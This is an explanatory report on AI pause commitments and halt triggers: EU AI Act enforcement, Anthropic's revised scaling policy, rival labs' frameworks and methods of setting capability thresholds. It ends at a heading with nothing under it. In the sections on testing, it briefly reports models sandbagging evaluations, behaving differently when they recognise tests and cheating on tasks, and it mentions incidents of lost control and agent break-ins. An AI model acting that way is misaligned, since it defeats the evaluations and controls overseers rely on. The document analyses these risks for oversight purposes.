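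Meta had promised in Seoul a year earlier not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. On paper, that was at least as strict as Measure 4.2. The main difference is that under the Code a regulator reads the company's reasons and can act on them, which could reasonably worry a company more than a promise with no penalty. Articles 55, 93 and 101 still apply to Meta. By refusing to sign, it gave up an easier way to show compliance and the chance that the Commission would count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

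The experts published three drafts before the final version. Lexis+, a legal information service, reports that the third, in March 2025, gave developers more room to choose their methods and removed the key performance indicators. Developers would also define their own criteria for judging whether safeguards had made a risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presented the changes as refinements that kept the Code's objectives. The changes were probably more than refinements, because fixed indicators would have let the AI Office measure every company against the same standard.

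The final version was due by 2 May 2025 and came out in July. It still lets the developer set the criteria, but within limits. For the four main risks, the developer must use measurable tiers based on capabilities, and a general statement that it has considered the danger is not enough. It must also include the safety margin and explain it to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

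Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, it set up a team of 38 people to oversee AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

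On 10 August, detailed rules came into force on how the Commission runs evaluations and cases that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules, including how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and reply to preliminary findings. These protections make a fine more likely to be upheld in court, but they make it take longer to impose.

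The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter a good deal, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own framework.

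When a journalist asked in September what the Commission could do about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. According to the European Commission, the independent scientists who advise it on the Act held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

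Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not opened formal proceedings against either company, fined either one or requested a recall.

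The AI Office has moved from general questions to specific ones in four months, which is fairly quick for a new regulator. But that pace would be too slow in an emergency. Five months after the Hugging Face breach in July, the Commission was still deciding whether to begin a case. In June, the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn almost at once, without any published criteria. European companies and their customers are much better protected from arbitrary orders than those in the US, but somewhat less protected from a model that needs to be stopped within days.

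### The separate rule for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act contains another test of acceptable risk, which people sometimes confuse with the Code's. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. The category includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on one would have to follow Article 9.

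Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, from both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. For example, if a recruitment tool gives lower scores to women who took time off to raise children, the provider should first try to change the design so that career gaps no longer affect the score. If this doesn't remove the problem, it can add controls, such as having a person review every rejection. It also has to tell employers about the tool's remaining weaknesses. The order of these steps closely follows ISO 14971. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance.

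Article 9 is legally binding whether or not the provider signs anything, and it requires the provider to finish testing a system before selling it. But it shares the Code's weakness. The Act does not define an acceptable residual risk, and for many systems, including most recruitment tools, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information to users. It suits a biased recruitment tool much better than a model that might escape.

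The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. For now, a company selling a recruitment tool has no duty under Article 9 to show that the tool's residual risk is acceptable, but the developer of the frontier model inside it must already assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55.

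## What AI companies have promised about pausing, and what they have done

The company frameworks that the AI Office now receives began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising to pause if it could not make its models safe as fast as it made them more capable. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, although it has delayed several models since.

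### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set out the safeguards each level required. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, such as a model that could help somebody with modest resources make a biological weapon, and required better filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model without these safeguards ready, it would have to pause until they were.

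When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the promise would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and rivals to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous level would help persuade governments to act. But Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, so the promise was vaguest about the models most likely to need a pause.

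Anthropic also said from the start that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked a global catastrophe.

### Eight versions in under three years

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed eight versions of the policy on its website:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards lag behind |
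| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Makes testing more flexible but keeps the promise |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to defeat sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise and adds public Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause anyway |
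| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the trust that helps oversee Anthropic more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies would have published them. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules, for example by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

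A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy eight days before it first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only people ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version widened that exception. Perhaps no company could have kept out the wider group either, but changing a requirement a week before it first applies suggests that the launch date influenced the change. Anthropic had the remaining safeguards in place at launch, so it did not have to pause.

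### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that the old policy required the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

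The company had also found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish there are more powerful models. Governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, which describes the strongest level of protection against spies as "currently not possible".

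Of these, only competition is a good reason to drop the promise. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic says it did. If the necessary safeguards do not exist, the old rule required a halt, possibly a long one, which was the point of having it. Even the competition argument is much stronger when the danger is misuse than when it is a company losing control of its own models.

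### The commitments that replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for a model that crosses the automated research threshold, which means it could replace Anthropic's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful government could not use it to help cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behaviour. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone.

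Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell. The third applies if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

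This wording comes from version 3.1, and Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 mention no change to it.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals will all have models past the threshold within three months. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. The first commitment does not require Anthropic to delay, because it is not clearly ahead, and the second does not either, because one rival is careless. Anthropic may have to copy some of the careful rival's methods, but it can go ahead with a model it cannot show to be safe. If the careless rival went out of business, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched the careful one.

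The first commitment also ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. A delay could therefore end because a rival had caught up, even if the model was no safer.

These commitments may already matter, because Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold. That month, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he does not think Anthropic has the kind of lead that would require it to delay.

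Anthropic must still explain its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must say whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies on a marginal-risk argument to continue, it must also describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Outsiders can dispute these claims, but the duty to publish them is much weaker than an obligation to stop if the argument fails.

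### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that its employees and outside observers had relied on. They had good reason to rely on it, because in October 2024 Anthropic still described version 2.0 of its policy as keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company also benefits from its reputation for restraint. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Anthropic also counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first version.

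The timing also looks bad. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automated research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In a medical trial, loosening a stopping boundary as the results approached it would undermine trust in the trial. The comparison is slightly unfair, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risk of misaligned models, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

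Anthropic's defenders reply that it changed the rule openly, before it had broken it. The company had always called the policy a living document, and version 2.0 already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went first. Anthropic says it would have been worse to keep the promise in name only, by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

The more important defence is that keeping the promise might have made everyone less safe. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with rough numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But this assumes that Anthropic's rivals would carry on unchanged if it stopped. Both percentages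 are also guesses, and a company is likely to overestimate its own trustworthiness.

Anthropic went back on what many people reasonably took its policy to mean, though it did not violate the policy itself. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Changing the policy openly was much better than quietly ignoring it, but employees and rivals now have less reason to believe the commitments that replaced the promise, since Anthropic can withdraw those too.

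### What the other companies promise

The other large American developers have similar policies. The table compares the versions they published in 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Company | Trigger | What stops | If a rival moves first |
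|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | At High, release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, further development too | May lower its safeguards, but must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated AI research | Release until a review finds the risk acceptable; for advanced AI research abilities, large-scale internal use too | May make its own measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
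| Meta | A model that would significantly help with a catastrophic attack ("High") or uniquely enable one ("Critical") | At High, release; at Critical, development | No separate clause, but a model may no longer "uniquely" enable an attack if a rival's model already does |
| xAI | Test results, such as answering at least 1 in 20 restricted questions or being dishonest at least half the time on an honesty test | Release; xAI may also shut down a running system in an emergency | No separate clause |
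| Microsoft | A serious risk from weapons, hacking or autonomy that it cannot sufficiently reduce | Development and deployment | No separate clause, but it considers how much the model adds to what existing tools can do |

On paper, Microsoft has the broadest rule. It promises to pause both development and deployment whenever it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check because they are numerical scores on specific tests. But those tests measure how a finished product answers questions, so a company could meet the limits by adding filters to a model it should not have trained.

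One careless release could loosen several of these rules. If a company sold a model that helped people make biological weapons, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards as long as they remained better than that company's. Meta could argue that its model no longer uniquely enabled an attack, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors might not apply. OpenAI's clause is the best of these because of its conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

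### The model held back for four months

In October 2026 Amodei published a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had criticised the company over its leaked AI safety bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that one of the nine was to delay releasing Anthropic's Mythos-class models by about four months.

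Anthropic first had these models in February, the same month it withdrew its promise to pause. Until June, it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. It then released the models generally, with stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The delay gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers could use a model of this kind. But by October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The four-month delay therefore covered at least half the period in which Mythos had no close rival at this task.

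A company probably would not give up that much of its lead without a serious reason, but the account comes from a chief executive defending his own record. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### The steps of 30 November

Amodei announced a larger set of delays on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Under the first, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends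 for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and protection of the model's weights than it could then provide. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

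The third step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had found they were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both restrictions but treats the six weeks as a release delay. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pre-train, and the pause in releases has no fixed length.

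Anthropic has delayed its next model and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved, and that the new group includes some of the most senior people working on capabilities. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search.

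According to Parekh, Amodei calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments but hopes to formalise them over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, at about the time the pre-training delay could end.

Some of these steps work better as halt rules than others. Someone inside Anthropic could easily check whether it had waited 14 days, if everyone agreed which models "advance the frontier". Under the other two delays, work can restart when Anthropic is satisfied, and the company has not published a standard that would let anyone else judge.

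### How much time the steps gain

The pre-training delay probably slows capabilities the least, although six weeks is much longer than 14 days. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this may be slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start pre-training in January with better methods than it had in November.

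The waiting period would apply to each new frontier model, so the delays could add up. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the six weeks Amodei calls "very substantial" would matter more to the commercial race than to when dangerous AI arrives.

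The main purpose of the pre-training delay was to improve security and alignment before the next model exists, and more than 100 additional people could achieve a good deal in six weeks. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could still be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only a day.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would risk its reputation for very little gain. Moving senior researchers to other work is also hard to explain as a normal part of the training cycle. But outsiders can't know when the run would otherwise have started without seeing Anthropic's earlier plans.

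ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors did not seem worried. One day's share price is weak evidence, but a company that expects investors to punish every delay may be overestimating the financial cost.

### Delays at OpenAI and Google

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run. These steps are the closest comparison to Anthropic's November delay, though Anthropic says its delay was not a response to any incident. Dearnaley claims that safety problems in the autumn slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks, but gives no source.

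OpenAI has delayed releases over safety concerns. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for almost nine months because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, so that it could run more safety tests, and released it the following month. That delay came at the right time, because OpenAI could not have recalled the weights after publishing them.

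Google appears to have announced no comparable halt in 2026. In 2021 it unveiled an earlier system, LaMDA, but did not release it widely, partly because it worried that the chatbot would give false or offensive answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four months later Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public.

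## How a trigger for an AI model is specified

The trigger for a halt can be a capability, an amount of computing, a level of risk, the lack of a convincing safety argument, a serious incident, or a jump in the speed of progress. The measures available earliest, before or during training, show the least about danger, while an incident shows the most but the harm may already have happened by then.

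### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. No other trigger can take effect so early, and an auditor can check the figure against records of chip use.

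But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. A trigger of 10²⁶ would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models need close attention, which is how the EU uses it, than for deciding which ones to halt.

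### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token by giving each possible token a probability. The score for each prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, without the minus sign. The average score over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

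OpenAI measures its models on a collection of its internal source code, as the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Probability |
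|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal therefore has a restart condition but no specific limit yet.

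Perplexity has some advantages over compute. It reflects improvements in training methods, and a model can't improve its score by thinking for longer. But it ignores everything a model learns after pre-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raised this as the first of three drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

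In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A pre-training limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If a word has a total loss of 1.2, a model that treats it as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it in two averages 0.6. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference.

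Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Responding to a similar objection, Davidmanheim says most other measures would be easier to game. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to misbehave. This is a good reason not to use perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

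### Why capability tests stand in for risk

Developers can't estimate risk by counting catastrophes, so they test models for the abilities a catastrophe would require. Estimating the risk from a test score then takes several more steps.

Suppose five groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without a model's help and a 1% chance with it, and the model's filters stop 90% of the groups from getting that help. The model then adds about 5 × 0.9% × 0.1, or 0.45 percentage points, to the yearly risk of an attack. To keep the added risk below 0.1 percentage points, the filters would have to stop 98% of the groups.

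A capability test provides evidence only about the 1%, and only indirectly. Testers might ask the model questions about laboratory work, infer from its answers whether it could guide somebody through that work, and then infer how much the guidance would help. The number of groups has to be estimated from other evidence. If there are 50 groups instead of five, the risk is ten times as high for the same test score. Capability tests are therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass the quick tests of biological knowledge.

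Tests of software skills have a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. The tasks mostly have checkable answers.

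Models do worse when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. But models had improved within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google found in its own. Naam had to convert scores from another index into task lengths, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a trigger based on benchmarks could fire long before a model can do the same tasks in practice.

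### How tests go wrong

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools, too little time or no extra training. The 15.5-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 shows how much ability later training can add to a model with almost the same loss. Before GPT-5's release, METR had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. Such a checklist helps only if the developer knows its model well and answers honestly.

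A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not doing this. METR also caught GPT-5 cheating many times, which can inflate a score. Such reviews are reliable only if a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls, current methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will become more aware of tests.

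As a second check for sandbagging, the AI Futures Project suggests briefly training the model on the kind of task in the test. If the model had been hiding an ability, the training would probably bring it out. This check is less useful for showing how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test. Suppose a model misuses its access in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 1 in 1,000.

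Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so too few hard ones were left to show its limit. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

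Better tests take a lot of human work. Timing three people on each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours. If models keep improving at the current pace, tasks four times as long as they can manage today would be too easy to test their limits in about seven months.

### Setting the safety margin

A trigger has to be set below the dangerous level because models keep improving between tests and while people decide what to do. Suppose a developer tests every three months and takes one month to decide. A model that falls just short of the trigger in one test could improve for four months before anyone acts. If the length of task it can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.16. The trigger therefore has to be at 1/2.16, or about 46%, of the dangerous level.

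| Doubling time | Time before anyone acts | Growth | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | 4 months | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 3.6 months | 4 months | 2.2 times | 46% |
| 3.6 months | 5 weeks | 1.3 times | 79% |
| 2.4 months | 4 months | 3.2 times | 31% |

Testing every month and deciding within a week, as in the third row, would allow a much higher trigger and so fewer unnecessary halts.

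The margin also has to cover measurement errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he calculated it. But if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short by about as much as people's speeds differ, the task lengths would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If a model became dangerous at 40-hour tasks, the delay alone would put the trigger at 18.5 hours, and allowing for this error as well would lower it to eight hours, both of which public models have already passed.

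This arithmetic treats every doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour the steps were close to even, so the calculation is reasonable for today's models if the pattern continues for longer tasks.

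It also assumes smooth growth, but a new model can be much better than the last. METR's trend covers public models, and a developer's unreleased models may be months ahead. Anthropic's charts in December 2026 included three unreleased models, the latest of which scored far above the company's best public model. The biggest uncertainty is the dangerous level, because the 46% is a share of that level and nobody knows what it is.

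### The rate of progress

Faster progress shrinks the safety margin, so a rule can use the rate of progress as a trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this as part of its automated research threshold. The rate counts as doubled if AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two without significant help from AI. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the rate, that ninefold gain would happen twice in a year, for an 81-fold gain.

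This trigger can fire before any particular dangerous ability appears, but it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Whether it fires also depends on which abilities people measure. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

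Collecting good data also takes time, and if the pace of progress has doubled, six months of measurements cover a year's worth of normal improvement. Anthropic's rule avoids some of this delay by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, but a forecast is even easier to dispute than a measurement. Even evidence from inside a company may not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

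### Numerical limits on risk

A rule could directly limit the probability of catastrophe. Under the AI Futures Project's total-risk test, the government would take a weighted average of estimates from several outside assessors. A company could then keep working if it switched to safer but less efficient methods, whereas a limit on capability would apply regardless of how safe its methods were.

The group bases its example of 1% a month on what it thinks the United States could achieve alone, rather than on how much risk anyone should accept. It supposes that good regulation could lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months.

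The group admits this limit is enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high. The catastrophe would also be far worse than a plane crash.

Such a precise limit can also hide very imprecise estimates. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%, a rule that uses the average (1.8%) would require the company to halt, while one that uses the median (0.2%) would let it continue. The rule therefore has to specify, before anyone has seen the estimates, how to combine them. Otherwise the company and its critics will each choose the method that suits them.

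A practical compromise is to use risk indicators, which are figures that people can measure directly and expect to rise or fall with the risk, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's filters. In the biological weapons example, the limit of 0.1 percentage points became a requirement that filters stop 98% of groups. Testers could check a figure like that every week without estimating the chance of an attack each time. Somebody would still have to revisit the assumptions behind it, since 98% would be far too low if there were 50 groups.

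### Failure to make a convincing argument

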